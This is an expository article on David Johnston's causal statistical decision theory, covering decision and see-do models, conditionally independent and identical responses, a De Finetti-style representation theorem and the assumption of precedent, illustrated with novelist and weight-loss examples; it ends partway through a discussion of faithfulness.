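# David Johnston's causal statistical decision theory and see-do models

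## Predicting the consequences of one's own actions: the decision model

Causal inference is the part of statistics that tries to predict the effects of actions from data. Most of its methods start from a theory of causation. The analyst draws a graph of causes and effects, or posits the outcomes each person would show under each treatment, and derives the effect of an action from that. David Johnston's work on causal statistical decision theory starts a step earlier, with a person who has some data and several possible actions, and wants to know the consequences of each. Johnston asks what that person must assume for the data to be useful.

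In his doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, *Statistical Causal Modelling and Decision Theory*, Johnston (2023) argued that a theory can help people predict the consequences of their own actions without offering any account of causation. He called the usual route through causal concepts a "causal detour". Johnston, Ong and Williamson then asked what could justify one such concept, the intervention, in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, published in the *Journal of Causal Inference* in January 2025. According to the article's contribution statement, Johnston conceived the project, developed the framework, wrote the proofs and drafted the text, while Cheng Soon Ong and Robert Williamson gave substantial guidance on the theory. The article lists Johnston's affiliation as the interpretability team at EleutherAI (a non-profit AI research group), Ong's as Data61 in Canberra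 and Williamson's as the University of Tübingen.

### A choice is not yet an intervention

A structural causal model is a directed graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a mechanism, a rule that produces its value from the values of its parents (the variables with arrows pointing into it), usually with some noise. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets one variable X to a value x from outside and leaves every other variable's mechanism unchanged. This differs from observing that X = x. A wet footpath is evidence of rain, but hosing the footpath does not make rain more likely, because hosing replaces only the mechanism that determines whether the footpath is wet.

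Now take a novelist who wants to sell as many copies as possible and is choosing between romance and science fiction. The example comes from Johnston and colleagues. The novelist has a large dataset of books and has run a causal discovery method on it, that is, a procedure that proposes a causal graph on the basis of general principles and the data. The graph has three variables: S, a book's sales in its first twelve months; G, its genre as the bookseller judges it; and R, the average sales of the writer's earlier books. In this model

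P(S | R, do(G = x)) = P(S | R, G = x).

So, among writers with the same record, setting the genre to romance produces the same distribution of sales as romance novels have in the data. The novelist knows their own record, R = r. If expected sales given R = r are higher for romance than for science fiction, and deciding to write a romance novel counts as do(G = romance), then the novelist should write one.

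But it isn't clear that deciding to write a romance novel counts as setting G = romance. G is set when a bookseller, or an algorithm, files the finished book under romance. The decision comes long before that and can lead to it in many ways. Perhaps the novelist has written science fiction for years, knows little about romance and doubts that they could write a good one. The graph is slightly reassuring here, since the discovery method found no sign of the extra dependences that genre-specific experience might produce. It gives no such reassurance if the novelist writes a book that any reasonable reader would call science fiction, but engineers it so that the bookseller's algorithm labels it romance. This also brings about G = romance, but it would be odd to expect the book to sell like an ordinary romance novel.

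Johnston and colleagues would accept two kinds of reason for equating the choice with the intervention. One is a derivation from plausible assumptions. The other is evidence that graphs from causal discovery predict what happens when people try in ordinary ways to change a variable. As far as they knew, nobody had discussed these questions before.

A close precursor to them appears in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), which defines an "atomic intervention" on a variable as a direct intervention that can only leave the variable alone or set it to one of its values. The paper points out that whether a decision qualifies depends on the causal relationships in the domain. Its examples include a physician who can pay a patient to take a treatment, or administer the drug without the patient's knowledge. The definition helps people who already know the relevant relationships,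 but the novelist was hoping to learn them from the data. If the novelist doesn't already know the right graph, they may well not know how to map their options onto it either.

In a related philosophical debate, Meek and Glymour suggested in 1994 that causal models offer new tools for formulating causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about. Pearl and Hitchcock endorsed the suggestion. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, raises three problems for it and thinks that fixing them leads more or less back to the earlier theories of Lewis and Skyrms.

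### Diet, surgery and limb removal

Body mass index is a harder case than genre because there are several well-known ways to change it. A person can diet, have gastric surgery or, in principle, remove a limb. Many researchers who have discussed the example agree that none of these is the canonical way to set someone's body mass index to a given value. A good causal model need not cover limb removal, since nobody does it to control their weight, but diet and surgery are both reasonable options, and one might hope that the model would cover both. If a discovery method produced a graph in which the effect on health of intervening on body mass index was identified (computable from the data), would it follow that diet and surgery have the same consequences? If not, which of them is the intervention?

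One response is that the question is ill-posed. Spirtes and Scheines argued that intervening on a composite variable, one that combines many finer-grained variables, has no clear meaning. Genre is also composite, since it combines the text, the book's appearance and the culture in which people read it. Judea Pearl, a central figure in the theory of structural causal models, appears to have held a similar position, that a model cannot predict an action's effect until somebody specifies which variables the action affects and how. On this view, the dieter and the novelist should both describe their plans in more detail.

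Johnston and colleagues reply that the principle is too strict, because it would rule out a lot of ordinary causal reasoning. Nobody can list everything that a new diet affects. A person who changes diet also visits different supermarket aisles, cooks with different pans and smells different food. One can still conclude that an overweight person who takes up a high-protein diet and loses weight will probably lower their risk of heart disease, without first ruling out an effect from each of these other changes.

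This seems right as an objection to the strict principle, but it doesn't explain why the ordinary reasoning is sound. A defender of Pearl could say that the dieter has tacitly specified that cookware does not affect the heart. That may be so, but it leaves open how the dieter knows this, and whether one could use data to learn the same kind of fact about a less familiar system. Structural models work well for sprinklers, rain and footpaths, where everybody knows the consequences in advance and can check the model against them. For systems that people understand less well, Johnston and colleagues say they don't know how to solve the mapping problem as posed. They instead try to help a decision maker predict the consequences of the actions actually under consideration, and they include interventions only if the learning principles and the data justify them.

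### Options, forecasts and a worked choice

The decision maker needs a forecast for each option, and a Markov kernel provides one. A Markov kernel is a function that takes an input and returns a probability distribution over outputs. Formally, a Markov kernel M from a space E to a space F assigns a number M(A | x) to every point x in E and every event A in F. For each fixed x, these numbers form a probability distribution on F, and for each fixed A, they vary measurably with x, a condition that matters only when E is infinite. When E and F are finite, a Markov kernel is a table of probabilities in which each row adds up to one.

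A decision model is a triple (P, Ω, C). C is the set of options, Ω is the sample space (all the ways things could turn out), and each comes with a collection of measurable subsets. P is a Markov kernel from C to Ω, which assigns each option α a probability distribution P_α on Ω. A decision model is therefore like an ordinary probability space, except that it has one distribution per option instead of a single distribution. Random variables are functions on Ω, as usual, so "sales" is the same function whichever book the novelist writes, and only its distribution depends on the choice.

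The model assigns no probabilities to the options. Johnston and colleagues argue that a decision maker's uncertainty about what they will choose ends once they have deliberated, whereas uncertainty about a random variable such as next year's sales remains even after one has built a good model. They leave the process of deciding out of the theory, though other people's past choices are in the dataset as ordinary random variables. Because the novelist's options have no probabilities, the model contains no overall probability of high sales, averaged over what the novelist might do, unless that probability is the same under every option. Nor can anyone use Bayes' rule to work back from high sales to the probability that the novelist chose romance.

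Here is a small decision model for the novelist, with invented numbers. The model supplies only the forecasts. The utilities, which measure how much the novelist values each outcome, are not part of it.

| Option | Poor sales (utility 0) | Modest sales (utility 4) | High sales (utility 10) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write romance | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Write science fiction | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.6 |

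The expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.2 for romance (the first row) and 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 for science fiction (the second), so this novelist should stick to science fiction. The romance row reflects the novelist's doubts about their own ability. Suppose that, in the dataset, romance novels by writers with the same record had poor, modest and high sales with frequencies 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A novelist who equates the choice with do(G = romance) will use those frequencies in the first row instead. The expected utility of romance then rises to 4.6, and the novelist will choose romance.

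Both tables fit the definition of a decision model equally well, since it mentions no graph or interventions and would also admit a table filled in at random. A novelist who is unsure which romance row to use can mix the two, giving weight w to the observed frequencies and 1 − w to the gloomier forecast. Romance is then the better choice if 4.6w + 2.2(1 − w) exceeds 3.6, which means w above about 0.58. So the novelist needs some reason to put w above that threshold, but does not need to be certain that the choice is an intervention.

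### When the option makes no difference

Johnston and colleagues use two notions of conditional independence to state such reasons precisely. Let X, Y and Z be random variables in a decision model.

Independence within each option, written X ⊥ Y | (Z, C), means that under every P_α, X is independent of Y given Z. It allows the distribution of X given Z to differ from one option to the next. Independence of the option itself, written X ⊥ (Y, C) | Z, adds the requirement that this distribution be the same throughout:

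P_α(X | Z) = P_α′(X | Z) for all options α and α′.

The novelist's problem shows how independence within each option can hold while the stronger condition fails. Suppose that, whichever book the novelist sets out to write, sales are independent of the cover design given the genre label. A book labelled romance might still sell well if the novelist was trying to write romance, and badly if the novelist was writing science fiction and tricking the algorithm into labelling it romance. Sales given the genre label would then depend on the option, so the stronger condition would fail. When the stronger condition holds, one can drop the subscript and write P(X | Z), much as in an ordinary probability model.

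C behaves almost like a random variable in these statements. The usual rules for manipulating conditional independences hold as long as C appears only to the right of the ⊥ symbol. This restriction is expected, since C has no distribution of its own.

The thesis develops more formal tools for working with the same object. Johnston extends standard probability theory, which uses a single distribution on a sample space, to a theory of "probability sets" for reasoning with a collection of distributions on the same space. The thesis also uses string diagrams, a graphical notation for stochastic functions that is also used in the appendices of the 2025 article. Wires stand for variables and boxes for Markov kernels, whereas a causal graph draws the variables as nodes and leaves the probabilistic functions implicit. Because the functions are drawn explicitly, one can write equations between diagrams,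 and bending or sliding the wires according to fixed rules always yields an equivalent diagram. Several of the article's proofs work by transforming diagrams in this way.

### Data seen before acting

So far the model contains forecasts but no data. To add data, Johnston and colleagues divide the variables into passive data, which are observations that the decision maker's choice does not affect, and consequences, which it can affect. They write the passive data as a long sequence X₁, X₂, X₃, … and use a single further variable, X_c, for what happens after acting. In the novelist's case, each book in the dataset contributes a triple of sales, genre and record, and so does the book still to be written. Some parts of that last triple may not depend on the choice. For example, the novelist's own past average is the same whichever book they write next. A decision model with this division is a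 see-do model, although the main text of the 2025 article and the abstract of the thesis use only the name "decision model".

For each option α, the kernel gives a joint distribution over the passive data and the consequences. The decision maker can condition this distribution on the data they have seen to get a forecast of the consequences, P_α(X_c | X₁, …, X_m). How much the data change the forecast depends on how the joint distribution relates them to the consequences. If the two are independent under every option, the novelist could collect another million romance novels without changing the forecast. A decision model therefore needs some assumption that connects what the decision maker sees with what happens when they act.

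One such assumption is that the decision maker's action is an intervention. An intervention on genre changes the distribution of G and leaves the distribution of every other variable, given its parents, as it was in past data. Because this assumption is the one that needs justifying, Johnston and colleagues try two others to connect past data to the consequences of actions. One is that past data and future consequences respond to their inputs in the same unknown way. The other, which is less demanding, is that other people have already done whatever the decision maker could do.

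## When past data and future consequences share the same response

Suppose that the distribution of sales, given a book's genre and its writer's record, is the same for every book in the dataset and for the one the novelist is about to write, whichever option the novelist takes. Modelling the choice as an intervention on genre also requires a distribution to stay the same, but only under one idealised way of setting the genre, whereas here it must stay the same under every option the novelist is considering.

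Johnston and colleagues call this assumption conditionally independent and identical responses, or CIIR. It concerns a sequence of pairs (D₁, Y₁), (D₂, Y₂), and so on, where Dᵢ is an input and Yᵢ is the output that goes with it. For books, the input is genre together with record, and the output is sales. H is the response function, an unknown Markov kernel from inputs to outputs. Under CIIR, every output responds to its input in the same way once H is given:

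P_α(Yᵢ | Dᵢ, H) = P_α′(Yⱼ | Dⱼ, H) for all positions i and j and all options α and α′.

In addition, each output is independent of the other pairs, given H and its own input. When H is unknown, the pairs are still evidence about one another, because each is evidence about H. For example, a romance novel that sells well raises the forecast for similar novels. Somebody who already knew H would learn nothing more from the sales of other books.

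### What the assumption buys

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Among writers with the novelist's record, books that the bookseller classes as romance sell 8,000 copies on average and science fiction sells 5,000. The novelist thinks that choosing to write romance will produce a romance-classed book with probability 0.9, and that choosing science fiction will do so with probability 0.1. Under CIIR, expected sales are

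0.9 × 8,000 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 7,700 for choosing romance, and

0.1 × 8,000 + 0.9 × 5,000 = 5,300 for choosing science fiction.

The forecasts differ by 3,000 copies times the difference between the two probabilities, so romance is the better choice whenever choosing it makes the romance label more likely. The novelist doesn't need to know in detail how the decision turns into a finished book, and can treat the choice as an intervention on genre, though an imperfect one, because the label may not come out as planned.

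The assumption is also very strong. If one of the options is to write science fiction and get the bookseller's algorithm to misfile it under romance, CIIR implies that this book will also sell 8,000 copies on average. Johnston and colleagues look to the symmetries of the problem for what would justify CIIR. They do not recommend that the novelist accept it.

### De Finetti's theorem

The model for this approach is a theorem by the probabilist Bruno de Finetti. Statisticians often treat observations as independent draws from an unknown "true" distribution. De Finetti thought this notion was nonsensical and replaced it with a judgement that the order of the observations doesn't matter. A sequence of random variables is exchangeable if reordering any finite number of them leaves its joint distribution unchanged.

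Suppose a forecaster thinks a coin is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of landing heads. The order of the tosses does not affect their probability, so heads then tails and tails then heads both have probability 0.16. But the tosses are not independent, because an early head is evidence that the coin favours heads. Two heads in a row therefore have probability 0.34, rather than the 0.25 that independence would require.

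By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence has this form. *The role of exchangeability in causal inference* (Saarela, Stephens and Moodie, 2020) gives a version in which there is a random distribution such that, conditional on it, the variables are independent draws from it. The observed frequencies converge to this distribution with probability one. A forecaster who is indifferent to the order of the data can therefore use the "unknown distribution" model without believing in any unknown truth beyond long-run frequencies.

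Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, applied the theorem to a person with a headache who is deciding whether to take aspirin. The person finds a group of people who have taken it and judges that the group's recovery times are exchangeable with one another, and that their own recovery time, if they took aspirin, would be exchangeable with the group's. They can then use the group's recovery times to forecast their own if they take aspirin, and those of a similar group who didn't take it to forecast their own if they don't. The second judgement connects the past data to the choice, but it can easily fail. Dawid notes that it may not hold if the current headache is unusually severe.

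Johnston and colleagues look for a single symmetry of the whole decision model that would do for CIIR what exchangeability does for independent draws. They credit Lindley and Novick (1981) with a precursor, which discusses an exchangeable sequence followed by one more observation that may not be exchangeable with it. Several later symmetries in causal inference involve altering an experiment, for example by exchanging the patients who receive each treatment. Johnston and colleagues' symmetry involves only rearranging and discarding data, so they can define it without describing any hypothetical experiment. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Toth, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2022) extends De Finetti's theorem for a different purpose, which is to learn causal structure from exchangeable data.

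### The two-armed machine

An obvious requirement, that swapping input-output pairs make no difference to the model, is too strong. Johnston and colleagues show this with a machine that has two arms, numbered 0 and 1. One arm always pays $100 and the other pays nothing. The decision maker doesn't know which is which and assigns each possibility a probability of one half. An expert who knows which arm pays goes first and always pulls that arm. A novice goes second and picks an arm at random. The decision maker sees which arms they pull but not what they receive.

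The machine responds to both people in the same way, so responses are identical. Write h₀ for "arm 0 pays" and h₁ for "arm 1 pays", and suppose that the expert pulls arm 0 and the novice arm 1. The expert's choice proves h₀, so the probability that the novice gets paid is

P(Y₂ = 100 | D₂ = 1, D₁ = 0) = 0 × P(h₀ | D₂ = 1, D₁ = 0) + 1 × P(h₁ | D₂ = 1, D₁ = 0) = 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.

Now let them trade arms. The expert's choice of arm 1 proves h₁, and the probability that the expert gets paid is

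P(Y₁ = 100 | D₁ = 1, D₂ = 0) = 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1.

In both cases one person pulled arm 1 and the other pulled arm 0. If swapping pairs made no difference, the two probabilities would be equal. They differ because only the expert's choice is evidence about the machine. The decision maker doesn't need to know why the expert is always right, since the probabilities would be the same if the expert's pull somehow caused the chosen arm to pay from then on.

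If both people had picked at random, each probability would be one half and the swap would be harmless. But in general, the inputs in a dataset are choices made by other people, who may have known something about the outcomes.

The remedy is to ask for the symmetry only after conditioning on some further variable W, which screens off whatever the inputs reveal. For the machine, W can be the identity of the paying arm. Johnston and colleagues call a model exchange commutative over W if, for every option α and every reordering ρ of finitely many positions,

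P_α(Y | W, D) = P_α(Y_ρ | W, D_ρ).

Y and D are the whole sequences of outputs and inputs, and the subscript ρ marks the reordered sequences. If every Dᵢ has the same value and W is trivial, this is ordinary exchangeability.

### Inflation

Exchange commutativity still allows models without a fixed response. If only one person is given $100, they become $100 richer in real terms, but if everyone is given $100, prices rise and the effect on a person's real wealth depends on how much they had before. The order in which the recipients are listed doesn't matter, so the model can have the required symmetry. But each person's real wealth depends on everyone's payments, so no function of that person's own payment alone can describe the response.

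Johnston and colleagues therefore add locality. A model is local over W if, under every option and for every i, the first i outputs are independent of all later inputs, given W and the first i inputs. This only approximates the intuitive idea that each input affects only its own output. For example, someone could flip a coin, then either copy the result as the second outcome or flip another coin. Either way, each outcome on its own is heads with probability one half, but locality alone does not prevent the choice from affecting whether the two outcomes match.

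Neither exchange commutativity nor locality implies the other. Suppose a model sets every output to the long-run share of 1s among all the inputs. Reordering finitely many inputs leaves that share unchanged, so the model is exchange commutative. It isn't local, because a person with input 0 gets output 1 if everyone after them has input 1, but output 0 if everyone after them has input 0. Conversely, a model in which each output depends only on its place in the sequence is local but not exchange commutative.

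Dawid is more permissive about this kind of interference. In a vaccination programme with herd immunity, one person's outcome depends on other people's treatments, but the exchangeability judgements can still hold if the interactions are symmetric enough. Dawid acknowledges that the resulting distributions are hard to interpret as frequencies.

### From symmetry to a response function

A model that is both exchange commutative and local over the same W is called input-output contractible. By Theorem 3.8 in the article, a model has this property exactly when any two equally long selections of pairs have the same distribution of outputs, given W and the same inputs in the same order, whatever the inputs of the pairs left out. For example, given W, books 1, 4 and 9 have the same output distribution as books 2, 3 and 7 if their inputs match in order. The model is called "contractible" because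 one can drop pairs and close up the gaps without changing it.

The central result, Theorem 3.17, connects this symmetry to CIIR under three side conditions:

- There are countably many possible input values.
- Under every option, each input value recurs infinitely often with probability one.
- The model is weakly data-independent, which means that, given the response function and its own input, an output is also independent of all other inputs, including later ones.

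Under these conditions, a model is input-output contractible over some W if and only if its pairs have conditionally independent and identical responses. Equivalently, there is one kernel L such that

P(Y₁ ∈ A₁, Y₂ ∈ A₂, … | D = d, H = h) = L(A₁ | d₁, h) × L(A₂ | d₂, h) × …

for all events A₁, A₂, … and all input sequences d. The probability has no subscript α because L is the same under every option. H is the limiting frequency of outputs for each input value, and it can itself serve as W.

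The proof turns the problem into one that De Finetti's theorem can handle. Suppose that the dataset begins with a romance novel that sold 9,000 copies, then science fiction that sold 4,000, then romances that sold 7,000 and 8,000, then science fiction that sold 6,000. Sort the sales into a table with one column per input value (leaving out the writers' records to keep it small):

| Occurrence | Romance | Science fiction |
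|---|---|---|
| First | 9,000 | 4,000 |
| Second | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| Third | 8,000 | still to come |

Each row puts the sales of different books side by side. It doesn't show what one book would have sold under each genre. Every input value has to recur infinitely often, because otherwise its column would run out of entries.

Johnston and colleagues show that input-output contractibility is equivalent to two properties of this table. First, the distribution of outputs for any sequence of inputs can be found by looking up a cell in the matching column for each input. Second, reordering the entries within each column, separately from the other columns, does not change the table's distribution. Swapping whole rows therefore also leaves the distribution unchanged, so the rows are exchangeable. By De Finetti's theorem, the rows are independent draws from a common distribution given H. Looking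 up the matching column for each input then gives the product formula above, with the same response to a given input wherever it occurs. The converse holds because, under the product formula, reordering or dropping pairs does not affect the distribution of the rest given H.

Weak data-independence fails when people choose inputs in response to earlier outputs, for example, when a writer checks last year's sales before picking a genre. Extending the results to such cases is an open question. This dependence also arises in the novelist example, because a writer's record is an average of earlier sales, so the input for a later book depends on the outputs of earlier ones.

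### A thousand books of one's own

The theorem gives the novelist a symmetry to think about, but an awkward one, since it only has to hold given some unspecified W. Enough data remove the awkwardness. Any infinite selection of pairs in which every input value keeps recurring is enough to determine H, and all such selections yield the same H. Theorem 3.18 draws the consequence for data-independent models whose inputs recur in this way. Let A and B be two such selections, and let i and j be positions outside A and B respectively. CIIR holds only if

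P_α(Yᵢ | Dᵢ, Y_A, D_A) = P_α(Yⱼ | Dⱼ, Y_B, D_B).

Both sides are forecasts of a new output given its input and an infinite body of data, and they must agree whenever the data and the input have the same values. The converse also holds if, under each option, some exchangeable distribution gives positive probability to every event that the model does.

Johnston and colleagues apply this to a novelist who has written 999 books and wants to forecast sales of the thousandth. The novelist also has an unlimited dataset of other people's books. Johnston and colleagues use this example to argue against CIIR.

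1. Under CIIR, other people's books and the novelist's own share one response function H.
2. The dataset is large enough to determine H without the novelist's own books.
3. Given H, the sales of the next book depend only on its own genre and record, so the other 999 add nothing to the forecast.
4. But the novelist's own books, written under similar conditions, are probably a much better guide to the next one than books by strangers under unknown conditions.

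The first three steps imply that the novelist should ignore their own 999 books, which conflicts with the fourth. Step 3 uses only the definition of CIIR, so it does not seem to depend on whether the novelist's record satisfies data-independence. A novelist who accepts step 4 must therefore reject step 1 or object to the unlimited dataset.

The conflict remains, although the record contains some information about the novelist's own books, because the record does not separate sales by genre. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 333 of the 999 books were romances averaging 2,000 copies and 666 were science fiction averaging 6,500. The novelist's record is then 5,000. If other writers with that record sell 8,000 copies of a romance on average, then under CIIR the novelist must expect the next romance to sell 8,000, even though the previous 333 averaged 2,000.

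It doesn't help much that real datasets are finite. In a finite dataset the novelist's own books do count, but each counts no more than a stranger's book with the same genre and record. If there are 10,000 comparable romances by other people, and the novelist's record was close to 5,000 throughout, pooling all the romances gives an average of about 7,800, still nearly four times what the novelist has been selling.

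Dawid similarly notes that a person could learn about aspirin from their own earlier headaches instead of other people's, and might get a different and "arguably more relevant" distribution. In practice, researchers also seem not to assume that observational and experimental data are interchangeable. They have compared estimates from the two for advertising and peer influence, which they would have had little reason to do under that assumption.

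Genre and record might still turn out to be all that matter. Johnston and colleagues allow for this and object only to assuming it from the outset. A cautious novelist could give CIIR a weight of, say, 0.7 and leave 0.3 for the possibility that their own books follow some other pattern. The combined model does not satisfy CIIR, because a run of failed romances would shift weight to the alternative, as it should. But the novelist then needs a forecast for the case in which CIIR fails, which CIIR cannot provide.

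The assumption is much easier to accept for things that people have engineered to be regular. A light switch turns on the light whoever flicks it, and a function in a computer program returns the same result for the same input. Someone who has watched other people use the switch has little to gain from a thousand trials of their own. Many systems that nobody designed may be just as regular, but one usually can't tell in advance which variables are. Even with code, one has to record the right inputs, because a function that also reads the clock will look erratic to someone who didn't write down the time. In the thesis, Johnston limits the objection to pairs that the decision maker can observe, so it does not rule out a shared response to inputs that are partly hidden.

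## Precedent: what I can do has been done before

Sales probably also depend on things other than genre and record, such as the writer's experience with romance. The dataset doesn't include that experience, but sales might still respond in a fixed way to genre and experience together. Johnston and colleagues call a model with this structure a latent CIIR model. Each output Y responds to an observed input X and a hidden input E, and the response to the pair (E, X) is the same in the past data and after acting. The model also has another observed variable, Z, such as the writer's identity, and the past values of (Z, E, X, Y) are exchangeable.

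The assumption of a hidden input can be trivial on its own. Any model with exchangeable data becomes a latent CIIR model if Z is constant and E is the pair (X, Y), since each output then copies a value that E already contains. Even with a more sensible E, the novelist's choice might lead to a value of E that never occurs in the data, in which case the data give no information about the resulting sales.

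### What precedent allows

Johnston and colleagues exclude this by assuming precedent. Let H be the long-run joint distribution of (Z, E, X, Y) in the passive data. When the variables are discrete, precedent means that for every option α and all values e and x,

if P(Eᵢ = e, Xᵢ = x | H) = 0, then P_α(E_c = e, X_c = x | H) = 0.

In technical terms, the distribution of (E, X) after the decision maker acts is absolutely continuous with respect to its distribution in the data. Informally, other people have already done whatever the decision maker could do, in the same circumstances. The decision maker does not need to know which records show this.

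Precedent says nothing about proportions. Under precedent, the forecast after acting is

P_α(Y_c | X_c = x, H) = Σₑ P(Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, Eᵢ = e, H) × P_α(E_c = e | X_c = x, H).

The data determine the first factor for every combination that acting could produce, at least for someone who could see E. The second factor can change with the option.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that romances by writers with the novelist's record sell an average of 9,000 copies if the writer has experience with the genre and 3,000 if not. Experienced writers wrote five sixths of these romances, so the observed average is 8,000. Among all the books in the data, whatever their genre, half are by writers with this experience. If sales had a shared response to genre and record alone, the novelist could expect to sell 8,000 copies. A perfect intervention on genre leaves the distribution of experience unchanged and makes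 experience independent of genre, so expected sales would be 0.5 × 9,000 + 0.5 × 3,000 = 6,000. Precedent allows any average from 3,000 to 9,000, and a novelist who has never tried romance should expect 3,000.

Precedent does rule out some of the stranger options. A novelist who plans to write a book that is plainly science fiction but engineered to get a romance label has no precedent if the data contain no such book. Likewise, someone considering removing a limb to lower their body mass index has no precedent if nobody in the data has done so. But precedent also permits actions that are very rare in the data, which is a problem when the data are finite.

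### Practitioners, weight and mortality

Precedent leaves a wide range of forecasts, so the decision maker needs a way to find out whether E matters without seeing it. Johnston and colleagues introduce their method with a health example.

A decision maker has data on people who have used dietitians, sports coaches, general practitioners, bariatric surgeons or none of these. Z is the type of practitioner, X is the person's body mass index at the start of the study, and Y is whether they died during a long follow-up. The decision maker wants to know whether managing their own weight would improve their prospects. They can't see how or why each person tried to lose weight, but presume that both differ across the groups.

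If these hidden differences affected mortality among people with the same body mass index, the groups should have different mortality rates at that index. If the rates are the same, only body mass index appears to matter, however a person reached it. The decision maker can then use the rates in the data to predict the result of their own plan, such as a diet or surgery.

The inference could fail in two ways. First, nearly everyone may end up dieting, whichever practitioner they see, so the data contain little evidence about the effects of surgery. Second, dieting may be healthier than surgery at the same final weight, but the surgeon's clients may have been healthier to begin with, by exactly enough to make the death rates equal.

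A binary version makes the need for an exact balance clear. Let E = 1 for surgery and E = 0 for dieting, and compare a surgeon's clients (Z = 0) with a dietitian's (Z = 1). Assume for simplicity that the practitioner makes no further difference to mortality once the method and body mass index x are given. Then

P(Y = 1 | x, Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | x, Z = 0) = [P(Y = 1 | x, E = 1) − P(Y = 1 | x, E = 0)] × [P(E = 1 | x, Z = 1) − P(E = 1 | x, Z = 0)].

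If the two groups have equal death rates at x, the product is zero, so either the method makes no difference to mortality or surgery is equally common in both groups among people at x.

Suppose half of the surgeon's clients and a fifth of the dietitian's have surgery. By Bayes' rule, the odds of surgery among clients at x are the odds in the whole group times the ratio P(x | E = 1, Z) / P(x | E = 0, Z). The group odds are 1 for the surgeon's clients and 1/4 for the dietitian's, so surgery is equally common at x in both groups only if the ratio is exactly four times as large among the dietitian's clients. The table shows what happens at a body mass index of 27 if 10% of people with that index die after surgery and 6% after dieting.

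| Group | Had surgery | Reach 27 after surgery | Reach 27 after dieting | Had surgery, among those at 27 | Died, among those at 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's clients | 50% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 8% |
| Dietitian's clients, no balance | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 6.8% |
| Dietitian's clients, exact balance | 20% | 40% | 10% | 50% | 8% |

Without the balance, the decision maker can tell from the difference between 8% and 6.8% that something hidden matters. With it, the decision maker sees 8% in both groups and may expect 8% after surgery, when the true figure is 10%.

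### From independence to a shared response

Johnston and colleagues exclude such balances by assuming absolute continuity of conditionals (ACC). The decision maker has concluded that Y is independent of Z given X, but is still uncertain about the distribution of X given E and Z. ACC requires that, given P(Y | E, X, Z) and P(E | Z), this uncertainty have a density, so any set of distributions with zero volume has probability zero.

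In the example, a graph can show the dietitian's clients' chance of reaching 27 after surgery against their chance after dieting. The possible pairs of chances form a square, and the balanced pairs lie on a straight line through it. A line has no area, so a decision maker whose uncertainty has a density over the square assigns probability zero to the balance.

Theorem 4.7 in the article applies to latent CIIR models in which E, X, Y and Z are all discrete. If the model satisfies precedent and ACC after the decision maker has conditioned on the independence of Y from Z given X, then the pairs (X, Y) have conditionally independent and identical responses, including the pair that results from acting:

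P_α(Y_c | X_c, H) = P(Yᵢ | Xᵢ, H).

The proof generalises the binary case. The observed independence is a polynomial equation in the probabilities of X given E and Z. If Y depends on E given X and Z, the equation is non-trivial, so its solutions have zero volume and ACC gives them probability zero. Y therefore does not depend on E given X and Z. Together with the observed independence, this makes Y independent of E and Z jointly, given X, in the passive data. Y responds to (E, X) in the same way in the passive data and the consequences, so the result extends to the consequences, but only for combinations that occur in the data. By precedent, acting can produce only those combinations.

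The theorem also lets the novelist check whether other writers' books are a good guide to their own. Let Z be the writer's identity. If the novelist's earlier romances sold 2,000 copies on average and other writers with the same record sell 8,000, then sales depend on identity given genre and record. The theorem's condition fails, so it doesn't justify pooling the novelist's books with those of other writers.

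This works only if Z is informative. If Z were a coin toss with no connection to anybody's weight or treatment, death rates would be the same for heads and tails at every body mass index, even if surgery were far more dangerous than dieting. ACC excludes this case too, because X would have exactly the same distribution for heads and tails given E, and such exact equality also has no volume. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Bayesian networks aren't necessarily causal* lists "variety" as a separate ingredient of a result like this one, meaning that people have observed the phenomenon in a meaningfully varied range of circumstances.

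### Why an exact balance would be a coincidence

A sceptic could object that ACC comes close to assuming the conclusion. Somebody who has seen equal death rates and still thinks the method matters must put all their probability on the balanced line, which violates ACC. The sceptic could ask why the decision maker should give up the idea that the method matters rather than give up ACC.

Johnston and colleagues answer with two assumptions also used in causal discovery. The first is that edges are often missing from causal graphs, so an independence due to a missing edge has positive probability. The second, the principle of independent causal mechanisms, is that the mechanisms in a graph are not precisely aligned with one another. If an exact balance has probability zero and a missing edge has any positive probability, anyone who observes the independence should attribute it to a missing edge.

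They take a precise version of the principle from Meek (1995), *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks*. Each variable's mechanism has its own free parameters, and the joint probability distribution over all the parameters has a density. For example, with two practitioners, two methods and three categories of body mass index, the mechanism for body mass index has eight free parameters, because each of the four combinations of practitioner and method needs two probabilities (the third follows because the three add up to one).

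A distribution is faithful to a graph if its only independences are those that the graph's structure implies. Meek proved that, for discrete variables, the parameters that violate faithfulness have zero volume. Each accidental independence corresponds to a polynomial equation, and the solutions have zero volume by Okamoto's lemma, which Johnston and colleagues also use. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) contains a similar result for distributions that may need infinitely many parameters. The faithful distributions form an open and dense set, so the unfaithful ones are nowhere dense.

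To see how this supports ACC, start with a graph in which the practitioner and the hidden method both affect body mass index, so Z → X and E → X, and leave every other edge open. Suppose that mortality turns out to be independent of practitioner given body mass index. Faithfulness then rules out several edges:

- There can be no edge between practitioner and mortality, since it would make them dependent.
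- There can be no edge between method and mortality. Among people with the same body mass index, the practitioner is evidence about the method, because both affect the index, and the method would in turn be evidence about mortality.
- Mortality can't affect body mass index, because the practitioner would then be evidence about mortality among people with the same index.

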